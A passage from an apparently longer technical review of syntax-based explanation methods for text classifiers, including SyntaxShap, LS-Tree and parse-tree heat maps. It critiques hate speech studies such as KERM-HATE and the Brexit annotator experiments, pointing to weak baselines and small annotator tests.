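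In "send them home", "send" is the root and the other two words depend on it. Adding "them" raises the classifier's score by 12 when the text is empty, by 30 when it is "send", and by 60 when it is "send home", so the explanation gives "them" the average, 34. "Home" gets 10. "Send" gets 0, although deleting it from the full phrase would lower the classifier's score from 60 to 12.

This happens because every other word is deeper in the tree, so the root can only be added to an empty text, and its score depends on that single comparison. The root is usually the main verb, which may have little effect on a label until it has a subject or an object. Amara and colleagues also offer a weighted version, SyntaxShap-W, which divides each score by the word's level because they assume that words near the top matter more, but a root that scored 0 still scores 0 after the division.

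The scores in the example add up to 44, whereas Shapley values would add up to 60. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve this total, but argue that this does not make the explanations worse.

A level can also include words from different branches of the tree. In "the old dog chased a cat", part of the score for "old" comes from adding it to "chased cat", without "dog", the noun it modifies. SyntaxShap's definition therefore doesn't ensure that related words are treated as coherent units, although *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) credits it with doing so. The method does save a lot of computation. A 15-word sentence with 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2 words at its five levels has 58 allowed groups, compared with 32,768 for the full Shapley value.

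### What the SyntaxShap tests found

Amara and colleagues tested the method on two language models, GPT-2 and the much larger Mistral 7B, with three sets of short English sentences from which they had removed the last word. They kept the half of the words with the highest scores and measured the total fall in the probabilities of the model's ten likeliest next words. As with sufficiency, lower is better. These are the results for sentences from everyday stories:

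| Method | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.657 | 0.578 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.705 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.723 | 0.284 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.612 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.637 | 0.414 |

SyntaxShap did best on Mistral, but on GPT-2, removing one word at a time, about the simplest method there is, beat both versions of SyntaxShap in all three sets of sentences. The Mistral results are also odd, because ordinary Shapley values and one-word removal did worse than random scores on all three sets, after doing far better than random on GPT-2. I find it hard to see why a reasonable measure of importance would be worse than chance for one model, so I would not put much weight on SyntaxShap's win there. The baselines also lack a version of SyntaxShap with a scrambled tree, so any benefit could come from restricting the groups in any way, rather than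 from grammar.

Mistral continued 22 sentences as if a negative word were absent, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negative word as the most important word in more than 80% of these cases, although one would expect it to get a low score. Amara and colleagues conclude that the model reasons differently from people and that a faithful explanation need not match human expectations.

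That may be right, but the scores could also be wrong. SyntaxShap did well on average on this set of sentences, but it may still have been inaccurate on these 22. Amara and colleagues could have checked more directly by deleting "not" and comparing the predictions. They had suitable sentences, including 90 pairs for which Mistral predicted the same next word despite a change such as adding "not".

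They recommend the method only for English sentences with simple grammar, because the parser makes mistakes on others. This would exclude many tweets. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* objects that explanations based on surface syntax diverge from human expectations when they overlook the meaning of the words. This objection concerns plausibility, and a method could have this flaw and still be faithful.

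### A tree fixed in advance

Chen and Jordan (2019), in *LS-Tree*, use a constituency tree and apply it to classifiers. They run the model once for each node, showing it only the words under that node, and then look for word scores that add up as closely as possible to the results. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the collection of word groups in the tree and $\psi_i$ the score of word $i$, they minimise

$$\sum_{S\in\mathcal{O}}\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\psi_i\Big]^2$$

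A standard parse of "send them home" puts all three words directly under one verb phrase, so the only groups are the single words and the whole phrase. Their scores are 0, 12, 0 and 60. The best fit is 12 for "send", 24 for "them" and 12 for "home". Here are the three methods side by side:

| Method | send | them | home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 19 | 31 | 10 | 60 |
| SyntaxShap | 0 | 34 | 10 | 44 |
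| LS-Tree | 12 | 24 | 12 | 48 |

LS-Tree gives "send" and "home" the same score because it never runs the model on "send them", the pair that would have distinguished the two words. If the tree contained every possible group, the method would produce the Banzhaf value, which is related to the Shapley value but gives all groups equal weight. Chen and Jordan prove that LS-Tree is the only consistent way to extend the Banzhaf value to a restricted collection of groups.

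LS-Tree also measures interaction, defined as a departure from simple addition. For each phrase, it compares the word scores fitted with and without the phrase's own result. Without the result for the whole phrase, the scores in the example would be 0, 12 and 0. Including it raises each score by 12, so the phrase has an interaction score of 36. A model that just adds up word weights would score zero at every phrase. LS-Tree can therefore show that a phrase had no effect beyond its words, which a KERMIT heat parse tree cannot do.

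Chen and Jordan applied this method to four classifiers of film and business reviews. They compared each model's LS-Tree scores with the weights of a model that only adds up words. BERT's average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.48, lower than that of two older kinds of network on all three datasets, so BERT departed furthest from simple addition. In one review, BERT's strongest interaction was at the node joining "funny" to "but perilously slight". This suggests that BERT had learned something about "but" that a model that only adds up words cannot learn.

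They restrict the groups because people are unlikely to accept arbitrary combinations of words as explanations. This argument is about plausibility, and it gives no reason to think that the model combines words in the same groups as a parser.

### A tree built from the model's responses

Zhang and colleagues build the tree from the model's own behaviour, without a parser. They treat a pair of words as a single player and calculate its Shapley value, then subtract the two words' individual Shapley values, each calculated with the other word absent. The difference is the pair's interaction benefit.

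For "send them", the pair is worth 45, "send" without "them" is worth 0, and "them" without "send" is worth 12, so the benefit is 33. For "them home" it is only 15. The program joins the neighbours whose interaction is largest relative to the other effects around them, which here are "send" and "them". It then treats the result as a unit and repeats the process up to the whole sentence. The tree has a node for "send them", which the constituency tree lacks. (The dependency tree has a link between the two words, but LS-Tree does not use it.)

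To check the method against known answers, Zhang and colleagues built 2,048 small logical functions from ANDs and ORs. Their trees recovered 97.8% of the true groups on average. The best-known competing method averaged 49.9%, finding nearly all the groups in half the functions and none in the other half. Logical functions are much simpler than BERT, so this result only modestly supports the trees of real classifiers.

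They then compared the trees of trained models with a parser's constituency trees, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The trees from BERT trained to judge sentiment scored 17.7, hardly better than random trees at 16.3. Those from BERT trained to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable scored 36.1, against 15.1 for random trees. A tree that splits off one word at a time from the left scored higher than BERT on both tasks (47.4 and 60.5), because English phrases tend to branch to the right. So even on the grammar task, BERT grouped words quite differently from the parser. For sentiment, most of the trees picked out clearly positive or negative phrases in their early steps.

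Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, found much the same with a different procedure and an older type of network. The trees from their two sentiment classifiers had similarities of 29.7 and 30.2 with a parser's trees, against 27.6 for random trees. But when they trained new networks to process sentences in the order the extracted trees prescribed, these networks reached at most 63.3% accuracy on whole sentences, compared with 82.2% and 85.3% for the original classifiers. Zhang and Nie conclude that the trees did not capture the classifiers' real computation.

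### Answers limited by the choice of units

A tree derived from the model is better evidence of which words the model combines. Any resemblance to a parser's tree is then a finding, whereas a method that starts from a parse assumes it. LS-Tree can show how much a phrase matters, but not that the classifier combined "send" with "them" and handled "home" separately, because it has no unit containing only "send" and "them". SyntaxShap likewise returns a score for every word at every level, whether or not the model is sensitive to grammar.

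Derived trees also have limits. The program of Zhang and colleagues joins only neighbours, so it cannot represent a direct interaction between words at opposite ends of a sentence. Its Shapley values are estimates, which were less stable for BERT than for the other models they examined. A fixed parse also suits a specific question better, such as whether a classifier responds to negated adjectives, because it provides the same kinds of units in every sentence.

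The way words are grouped can change the quality of an explanation even when the model stays the same. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups themselves. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare for a customer who won't eat raw meat. When the user grouped the text into whole sentences, the explanation had a fidelity of 0.77, based on how fast the answer changes as the highest-scoring words are removed or restored. Fidelity rose to 0.96 after the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish". The sentence-level explanation couldn't show which part of a sentence had mattered, though it wasn't false.

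In their user study, four experts preferred groups drawn by people in 64% of comparisons and MExGen, which uses a language-processing library to split text into sentences, phrases and words, in 28%. These preferences measure plausibility, and four experts is a very small sample.

### Explaining a copy of the model

*From Text to Graph* (Yáñez-Romero, Montoyo and colleagues, 2025) explains BERT indirectly by training a second model to imitate it. A parser turns each sentence into a constituency tree, not a dependency tree, and the tree becomes a graph with one node for each word and one for each phrase. A graph neural network, which updates each node's vector using the nodes linked to it, learns to predict the labels BERT assigned. A search program then looks for a small connected part of the graph that accounts for the network's decision. In the published experiments, this part could have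 at most two nodes, such as a noun phrase and a word directly under it.

For news stories that the copy correctly classified as science and technology, the important words included "computer", "IBM" and "unfriendly". The copy came close to BERT on news topics, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.93 against 0.94, but was weaker on film review sentiment, at 0.85 against 0.92.

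The paper doesn't make clear whether the copy's F1 measures agreement with BERT or with the datasets' labels. This matters because two models with similar scores can make different mistakes. If BERT is wrong on about 8% of the film reviews and the copy on about 15%, they could disagree on as many as 23%. When they disagree, the copy's reasons cannot explain BERT's decision.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the two models work the same way. Suppose "dreadful" and "acting" always appear together in the test reviews. A classifier that relies on "dreadful" and a copy that relies on "acting" would then agree on every review, but a completely accurate explanation of the copy would give the wrong word for the original. The search program cannot detect this mismatch because it measures only fidelity to the copy. Detecting it would require deleting the chosen words and running BERT again.

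Each word node in the copy starts with BERT's final vector for that word, so a node for "boy" may influence the prediction because its vector also contains information about "African". The copy may also be able to predict the label from these vectors with little use of the links between them. Training another copy with scrambled links would show how much the parse contributed.

### Classifiers with grammar as their input

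Another approach is to build a classifier that takes grammatical relations as inputs, so there is no hidden use of words to uncover. If the classifier is simple enough, its explanation is the decision procedure itself and is therefore faithful by design, but not all classifiers of this kind are that simple.

Alorainy and colleagues looked for "othering", language that divides people into "us" and "them". Pronouns for both groups appeared in 17.6% of the hateful tweets in their evaluation data and in 0.9% of the rest. The data had about 7,500 tweets, of which 529 were hateful, so a rule that flagged every tweet with both kinds of pronoun would catch about 93 hateful tweets and wrongly flag about 63 others. To cover more cases, they ran a dependency parser and kept 6 of its 51 relation labels, including subject, direct object and adverbial modifier. They combined the resulting word pairs, such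 as "send" and its object "them", with other words from hateful tweets and a list of pronouns.

The table gives F1 scores for hateful tweets by the characteristic that they targeted.

| Target | Best earlier method | Othering features | Features plus embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Disability | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Race | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

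The readable features did better than earlier methods only for religion, and even there the published F1 of 0.90 is inconsistent with the published precision and recall, both 0.82. The best results came from turning each tweet into a vector of 600 learned numbers and passing it to a neural network. A person can read the input features but can't see how the network used them, so this system needs a post-hoc explanation as much as BERT does. The scores are probably also too high, since Alorainy and colleagues took some of the features from hateful tweets in their evaluation data.

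Gémes, Kovács and Recski (2022), in *Offensive Text Detection Across Languages and Datasets Using Rule-based and Hybrid Methods*, classified posts with rules that people can read. They converted each post into a semantic graph, which records who did what to whom, rather than a dependency tree. A program suggested small graph patterns that helped separate offensive posts from others, and the researchers chose which ones to use as rules. The system labels a post offensive if at least one rule matches, so the matching rule fully explains that label.

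Adding a syntactic condition can make a word-based rule more precise. In one training set, the word "shame" occurred in over 200 offensive posts and 43 harmless ones. Requiring the object of "shame" to be a word like "media", "party" or "government" reduced the false alarms to 8, but also cut the correct matches to 103.

This trade-off held generally. The table compares the rules with a BERT model trained on all the data in the same language. Precision is the percentage of flagged posts that were offensive, and recall is the percentage of offensive posts that the system flagged.

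| Dataset | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | BERT: precision | BERT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, GermEval 2021 | 65.4 | 9.7 | 72.9 | 35.4 |
| German, HASOC 2020 | 92.4 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 93.0 |
| English, HASOC 2021 | 87.2 | 45.1 | 80.3 | 95.2 |
| English, HASOC 2020 | 95.3 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| English, HASOC 2019 | 73.2 | 35.1 | 59.6 | 76.7 |

The rules were more precise on four of the five datasets but missed more offensive posts on all five. On GermEval they missed nine out of ten. Gémes and colleagues suggest that moderators might still prefer the rules where precision is above 95%, because anyone can see why the system flagged a post.

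The rules that matched most often contained only one word, such as "stupid" or "disgrace", so these systems relied heavily on trigger words despite being transparent. Their transparency did make the problem easy to find and correct, since a moderator can delete a bad rule.

*Dependency AI* (Ahmed and Hammond, 2026) detects AI-written text without using the words themselves. It records only the sequence of relation labels (subject, object, determiner and so on), counts single labels and neighbouring pairs, and gives the counts to a classifier made of many small decision trees. Its accuracy in distinguishing human writing from the output of six language models was 88.9%, against 97.0% for RoBERTa. Both did much worse on types of text missing from their training data. On scientific abstracts and papers from one unseen source, accuracy fell to 28.5% for the dependency method and 36.6% for RoBERTa.

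Discarding the words did not always reduce accuracy. On the simpler task of separating human from AI text in English, the dependency method reached 98.0%, compared with 93.1% for XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa.

Ahmed and Hammond explain the classifier by ranking the features that reduced its training error most. The ranking describes the model as a whole and does not explain individual decisions. The top feature for English was the label the parser uses when it cannot specify a relation. That label may mark unusual grammar or just a parser error, so even an accurate ranking leaves it unclear what distinguished the two kinds of writing.

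A hate speech classifier that saw only relation labels would have to treat "Max is an African boy" and "Max is an American boy" identically, which would rule out the error KERM-HATE made. It would also have to classify "send them home" and "take them home" the same way.

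## What parse-tree explanations found in hate speech classifiers

Two studies from 2022 used KERMIT's heat parse trees to investigate why a classifier called a post hateful. Mastromattei et al. looked for prejudice in KERM-HATE, a classifier they built by joining KERMIT to BERT. The second study, by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, compared classifiers trained on labels from two groups of people, one of which belonged to the communities that many of the posts attacked. Both studies used constituency trees.

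### The idea that syntax would reduce prejudice

Mastromattei et al. used KERM-HATE to test whether a classifier that relied heavily on sentence structure would depend less on identity terms such as "African". They expected it would, because classifiers that rely on words tend to pick up trigger words. They called structural features "naturally ethically-unbiased", since the structure of a sentence doesn't convey an opinion about any social group.

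The design did little to enforce this, because KERMIT's vector encodes the words along with the grammar, and BERT also receives the whole sentence. A stricter test would have removed the words from the trees and left BERT out.

KERM-HATE also combines the parse tree and BERT differently from KERMIT, which affects the explanations. It joins the output of the parse-tree branch to BERT's CLS vector, then passes both through four more layers, whose widths alternate between 2,000 and 4,000 units. These layers mix the contributions of the tree and BERT, whereas KERMIT adds them together. If the layers contain the usual non-linear units, a unit may respond only when the tree and BERT both supply a certain pattern. That effect can't be attributed to either branch alone, but the heat parse tree shows only the tree's contribution.

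### The scores and the problem with the baselines

Mastromattei et al. trained and tested their models on three sets of tweets, using 80% of each set for training. The Davidson set has about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The Waseem and Hovy set has 16,849 tweets labelled as racism, sexism or neither, and the Founta set has 91,951 labelled as abusive, hateful, normal or spam. The table gives averages over ten runs. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

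| Model | Davidson: accuracy | Davidson: macro-F1 | Waseem and Hovy: accuracy | Waseem and Hovy: macro-F1 | Founta: accuracy | Founta: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| XLNet | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| KERMIT with BERT | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| KERM-HATE | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

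KERM-HATE had the best scores on every dataset, and Mastromattei et al. credit syntax for this. But much of the improvement came from the four extra layers. On the Davidson set, adding the parse tree to BERT raised macro-F1 by 0.06, and adding the layers raised it by another 0.12. On the Waseem and Hovy set, the tree added 0.04 and the layers 0.32. The tree contributed more than the layers only on the Founta set (0.05 against 0.03). The comparison lacks a model with the four layers and no tree, which would show whether the tree still helped once the network was larger. PeerJ's public *Review History* for the paper includes a request for a test that isolates the role of syntax.

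A more serious problem is that the BERT baseline is far too low. About 77% of the Davidson tweets have the label "offensive", so a program that always gave this answer would be right 77% of the time. BERT managed 67%. Other researchers have done much better with the same model:

| Accuracy (%) | Davidson | Waseem and Hovy | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 77 | 69 | 59 |
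| BERT in the KERM-HATE study | 67 | 73 | 54 |
| KERM-HATE | 80 | 91 | 64 |
| BERT in *AngryBERT* | 91 | 80 | 80 |
| BERT in *HateCheck* | 91 | – | 82 |

The class shares and the first row of better BERT results come from *AngryBERT* (Awal, Cao and colleagues, 2021). The figures in that row are recall, which appears to be averaged in a way that makes it equal to accuracy. The last row comes from *HateCheck* (2020), and its scores are micro-F1, which also equals accuracy when each tweet has one label. The dataset versions differ slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

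One possible cause is that Mastromattei et al. weighted each label in inverse proportion to its frequency, so a mistake on one hateful Davidson tweet counted as much as mistakes on 13 offensive ones. This can lower accuracy because the classifier predicts "hate speech" more often. But it should improve macro-F1, and BERT's macro-F1 was also only 0.48. As a rough comparison, BERT reached 0.70 in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), on the easier task of separating the hateful Davidson tweets from all the others.

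BERT also sometimes fails to learn at all. In *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), most runs on the Davidson set scored around 0.92, but several scored exactly 0.454, which is the macro-F1 from always choosing the more common of two labels. A few such failures would lower an average, but they would also make the runs differ widely, and BERT's accuracy in the KERM-HATE study varied by only about 0.03. Its accuracy was consistently poor, as one might expect if the researchers had kept BERT's own layers fixed. They did this in the main KERMIT experiments, but it is unclear from their description of the training whether they did it here.

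So the results do not establish that KERM-HATE beats a well-trained BERT. On two of the three datasets, it does much worse than BERT does in other studies. The exception is the Waseem and Hovy dataset, where its 91% accuracy is puzzling, though it would be impressive if someone could reproduce it. *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) reports an F1 of 81 for BERT on a slightly larger version of that dataset, and 88 for the best of several extended models.

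### Three tests with annotators

Mastromattei et al. then applied the version trained on the Davidson tweets to posts about two divisive events of 2020. One collection had 3,308 tweets and Instagram comments about the film *Black Is King*, chosen to stand in for the Black Lives Matter protests. The other had tweets about the US presidential election. In PeerJ's *Review History*, two reviewers objected that people of any ethnicity could have commented on the film, so the first collection cannot show how the classifier treats Black users. That collection does contain posts that mention race without hostility, such as "I'm proud to be an African."

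The researchers recruited 24 annotators, none of whom were born in the United States or belonged to the ethnic groups in the tests. They ran three tests with different people in each.

| Test | Sentences | Annotators | Result | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 34 | 10 | KERM-HATE matched the majority label for 41%, BERT for 11% | 0.19 |
| Inside-out | 25 | 10 | Annotators agreed with KERM-HATE's label 52% of the time | 0.24 |
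| Prejudice | 25 | 4 | Annotators saw bias 55% of the time | 0.87 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far annotators agree with one another. Zero is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the blind test, the annotators chose one of the three Davidson labels for each sentence without seeing the classifiers' labels. KERM-HATE matched the majority on about 14 sentences and BERT on about 4, while random guessing would match about 11. Because there were so few sentences, the 95% confidence interval for KERM-HATE's score is wide, roughly 26% to 58%, and the test doesn't show that it was better than guessing. It was probably better than this particular BERT, but BERT scored below the level expected from guessing and often labeled the film comments offensive.

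One reviewer asked for at least 100 sentences, but the published version still has 34. After the first revision, another reviewer complained that the researchers had defended the number of annotators when the objection was to the number of sentences.

For the inside-out test, a new group saw KERM-HATE's label together with the heat parse tree and answered yes or no when asked if they agreed with the label. Mastromattei et al. compare the 52% from this test with the 41% from the blind test and suggest that the explanations helped convince people. The two percentages aren't comparable, because only 30% of the sentences in the second test came from the first, and different people judged them. Those people also saw the classifier's label before answering, which makes it easier to go along with a doubtful one. Someone who would have chosen "offensive language" might accept "hate speech" as close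 enough.

The two tests also used different scoring methods. Suppose six out of ten people consider a sentence offensive, four consider it harmless, and KERM-HATE labels it "neither". The blind test counts this as a miss because the majority disagrees with the label. The inside-out test averages individual answers, so it gives a score of 40%. If every sentence split people six to four, and KERM-HATE always chose one of the two labels, the change in scoring alone would raise a blind score of 41% to 48%.

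A fair test of persuasion would randomly assign people to see the same sentences with the label alone, with the label and its tree, or with the label and a tree whose colours had been shuffled. If the shuffled tree persuaded people equally well, the content of the explanation would have made no difference. If the real tree was more persuasive, that would show only that the trees are plausible, not that they are faithful.

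In the prejudice test, four more people saw the same 25 sentences, labels and trees, and judged whether each label was the result of bias. Their kappa was 0.87, much higher than the 0.24 in the inside-out test. These values correspond to two annotators agreeing about 94% of the time on whether the label was biased, but only 62% of the time on whether it was right.

That contrast is easy to explain if the annotators followed a simple rule, such as answering yes whenever an identity term was brightly coloured. In the inside-out test, people had already complained that KERM-HATE focused on words for ethnicities, nations and genders. Annotators who applied that rule would agree with each other whether or not the colours were accurate, and a word's position in the tree alone can make its colour brighter. Their agreement shows that people read the trees in the same way, but not whether the classifier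 used the identity terms.

The 55% also can't be used to estimate how often KERM-HATE is biased, because the 25 sentences are not a random sample. The results of each test influenced which sentences the researchers chose for the next. The test also leaves the original question open, because nobody judged BERT's decisions for bias. KERM-HATE might be prejudiced but still less so than a classifier without syntax. Mastromattei et al. had hoped for a different answer, but they conclude that syntax does not remove prejudice. The best evidence for that conclusion comes from a much simpler experiment.

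### The African boy and the American boy

KERM-HATE labelled "Max is an African boy" as offensive but not "Max is an American boy". The sentences differ in only one word, so that word caused the change in label, whatever the heat parse trees show. The paper gives the labels but not the probabilities, so we cannot tell whether replacing "African" with "American" lowered the probability of "offensive" from 0.95 to 0.05 or from 0.51 to 0.49. One pair also cannot show whether the classifier reacts to African identity in particular or to any adjective that is uncommon in harmless training tweets. Testing "Brazilian", "Norwegian" and "tall" in the same position would help to separate these possibilities.

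The coloured trees are also supposed to show where the word has its effect. For the first sentence, Mastromattei et al. report high activity in the structure "[Subject] is [Object: African]". For the second, they report that this structure becomes less important and the second noun phrase more important. A constituency tree doesn't label subjects or objects, so these terms are the researchers' own interpretation. Most grammarians would not call "an African boy" an object, since the phrase describes Max.

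Swapping the word changes only the 38 subtrees that contain it, not the other 66, so any change in the tree's input must come from the word itself or from combinations that include it. The colours offer a hypothesis about which of those combinations mattered. If "[Subject] is [… African]" is the trigger, moving the word out of that structure should weaken the effect. One could easily test this with "Max met an African boy" and "An African boy met Max", though a careful experiment would also have to control for the change of verb.

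There is also a more basic uncertainty. The swap changes BERT's input as well as the parse tree, so the whole effect could have come from BERT, which the heat parse tree leaves out. KERM-HATE receives the two inputs separately, so the researchers could have changed one and kept the other:

| BERT reads | Parse tree contains | Label if the tree causes the effect | Label if BERT causes the effect |
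|---|---|---|---|
| African | African | offensive | offensive |
| American | African | offensive | neither |
| African | American | neither | offensive |
| American | American | neither | neither |

The two middle rows would show which branch was responsible, or that both were needed. Without them, the tree for "Max is an African boy" may show a part of the network that had little effect on the decision.

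An error caught in peer review shows how much readers have to take on trust. The first draft illustrated the method with "Mary is African" and "Mary is American", but the figure showed the same coloured tree for both. Two reviewers noticed, and one of them, who considered these examples especially powerful, asked for the correct image.

### Subtracting one tree from another

In the second study, *Change My Mind*, Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto (2022) asked whether people from different backgrounds have different reasons for calling a post hateful. They trained two copies of a classifier, each on the labels from a different group, and gave both the same sentence. They then subtracted one copy's heat parse tree from the other's to get what they call a contrasting tree.

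If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values that models $A$ and $B$ give to the same part of a tree, the contrasting tree for $A$ shows

$$\max(0,\; v_A - v_B)$$

Negative differences become zero, so each pair of models produces two contrasting trees. The following values are invented, but they follow the pattern that the researchers describe for the tweet "Time to kick Islam out of Britain":

| Part of the tree | Control model | Target model | Control minus target | Target minus control |
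|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verb phrase | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "kick" | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Islam" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "out" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Both models labelled this tweet as hate speech. In the real trees, the control model's activity was spread over "time", the node above it and a large phrase to the right. The target model's activity was concentrated on single words, including "kick", "Islam" and "Britain".

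Subtracting one model's scores from the other's only makes sense if both models use the same scale. Suppose the control model gives two words 0.4 and 0.8, while the target model gives them 0.2 and 0.4. In both models the second word is twice as important as the first, but the control model's contrasting tree highlights both words and the target model's highlights neither. A reader would conclude that only the control model relied on them. This could easily happen with layer-wise relevance propagation, because it divides up the output score, so a model with a higher score has more relevance to distribute.

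Two models trained on identical labels will still differ somewhat because they start from different random weights, so the method also needs a measure of that variation. The researchers trained each model ten times and could have measured it by subtracting trees from two runs with the same labels, but they report no such comparison.

### The Brexit tweets and their annotators

Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) collected the labels for *Whose Opinions Matter?* They started with about five million tweets from the week of the Brexit referendum in June 2016, filtered them with keywords about immigration, Islam and foreigners, and picked 1,120 at random. Six volunteers labelled every tweet. The target group was three people of Muslim background who were immigrants or the children of immigrants, and the control group was three researchers with a western background.

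The labels are good evidence that the two groups judged the tweets differently. On 62 tweets, all three members of the target group said "hate speech" and all three members of the other group said the opposite, while no tweet split them the other way. Kappa for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 within the groups but only from 0.20 to 0.28 across them. All six annotators agreed on the hate speech label for only 13 tweets.

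Akhtar and colleagues checked all ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, using an index that is high when the members of each group agree with each other but the two groups disagree. For hate speech, the real division scored 0.14 on average and the other nine scored between 0.06 and 0.09, so the difference was not a result of dividing any six people in half.

The cause of this pattern is less clear. The control group also had experience in linguistic annotation, which the target group is not described as having, and three people cannot represent a whole community. The pattern also has exceptions. Two of the three control annotators, but nobody in the target group, marked a joke about deporting the politician Anna Soubry as hateful.

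### What the Brexit models had learned

A model can reveal something about a group's reasons only if it has learned to predict that group's labels. High accuracy was easy to achieve on this dataset because hateful tweets were rare (106 out of 1,120, by the majority of all six annotators). If 8% of tweets are hateful, a program that labels every tweet "no hate" has an accuracy of 0.92 but a macro-F1 of 0.48, the average of its F1 for "no hate" (2 × 0.92 / 1.92 = 0.96) and its F1 for "hate" (0).

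The table compares this program, and another that flags tweets at random, with the models Mastromattei and colleagues trained. Weighted F1 weights each label by its frequency. The study does not report the control group's share of hateful labels, so the 8% is an assumption.

| Program or model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no hate" | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| KERM-HATE, control labels | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
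| Flagging 13% of tweets at random | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| KERMIT, control labels | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| KERM-HATE, target labels | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| KERMIT, target labels | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

KERM-HATE's accuracy was 0.92, but its results on the control labels are almost identical to those of a program that never finds any hate speech. Mastromattei and colleagues noticed the imbalance and drew their trees with KERMIT instead because it was better at finding hateful tweets. But KERMIT was hardly better than chance. It did about as well as random flagging on the control labels, and its accuracy on the target labels was 0.55. Always answering "no hate" would be more accurate than that unless the target group had called at least 45% of the tweets hateful. KERMIT's macro-F1 varied by only about 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so probably few of the runs produced a good model.

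The dataset is small, but other researchers have trained better classifiers on it. Akhtar and colleagues trained BERT on the target group's labels and reached an accuracy of 0.845 and a macro-F1 of 0.736. With the control group's labels, the macro-F1 was only 0.514, so those labels may be harder to learn from. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) used the same tweets in a public competition. The best systems had F1 scores of about 93, compared with 84 for always choosing the more common label. In *Change My Mind*, BERT's accuracy on the control labels was 0.61 and varied by 0.33 between runs, a sign that some runs had failed completely.

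The model flags tweets almost at random, which undermines the conclusion about the groups even if the heat parse trees are perfectly faithful. An accurate explanation of such a model describes accidents of its training, so it cannot describe the motives of the people whose labels the model failed to reproduce.

### Average depths of 1 and 1.7

Mastromattei and colleagues also tried to show that their example was typical. They analysed more than 8,600 subtrees from sentences that both models had labelled as hate speech. The active subtrees had an average depth of about 1 in the target model and 1.7 in the control model. The researchers infer that the target group's labels depend more on particular words, and the control group's on larger structures.

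The sample is smaller than the figure of 8,600 subtrees suggests. On a plausible parse, "Time to kick Islam out of Britain" has nearly 900 subtrees by KERMIT's way of counting, so ten tweets of that length could supply them all. Subtrees from one sentence also overlap heavily, so they are not independent observations. The paper says only that the subtrees came from "several sentences", and it gives no threshold for calling a subtree active. A lower threshold could include more of the large subtrees and change both averages.

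The two models also differed in ways unrelated to anyone's motives. The target group applied the label "hate speech" more readily and more consistently, so its model had more examples of hate speech to learn from, and their labels were less noisy. That alone might make the model depend on a few reliable words. One could check this by training models on all ten divisions of the six annotators, as Akhtar and colleagues did for the labels, and seeing whether the real division produces the largest difference in depth.

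Even a solid difference between good models would not show why each group chose its labels. If the target group objected to a tweet because it called for the expulsion of Muslims, a classifier could learn to predict their labels from "kick" and "Islam" without representing that objection. Another group might produce the same labels for quite different reasons, and the two models would then be identical. The direct way to learn why people chose a label is to ask them, for instance by having them mark the words that influenced them.

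### Later uses of the studies

Later researchers have used the Brexit labels and the idea of training separate models for separate groups. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) gave a language model, Llama2-13B, descriptions of individual annotators or whole groups and had it label the Brexit tweets from those points of view.

Casola, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-based Ensembling of Perspective-aware Models*, cite *Change My Mind* as an example of work on different human points of view. Their method combines the predictions of models trained on labels from different demographic groups, giving more influence to the more confident ones. They did not repeat the tree analysis, but for irony detection they included a comparison missing from that analysis, with models trained on randomly chosen groups of annotators. With BERT, the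 demographic groups gave a macro-F1 of 0.621, the random groups 0.573, and a single model trained on the majority label across all annotators 0.603. For hate speech, on a different dataset, the demographic groups scored 0.802 against 0.796 for the single BERT model, a much smaller advantage.

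## Tests that delete or replace words

Comprehensiveness measures how much a classifier's output changes when the words that an explanation marks are deleted, and sufficiency measures how much it changes when only those words are kept. Researchers now routinely report both scores for hate speech classifiers. Both depend only on the model and the explanation, so nobody has to judge whether the marked words look right.

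### Two scores from one model

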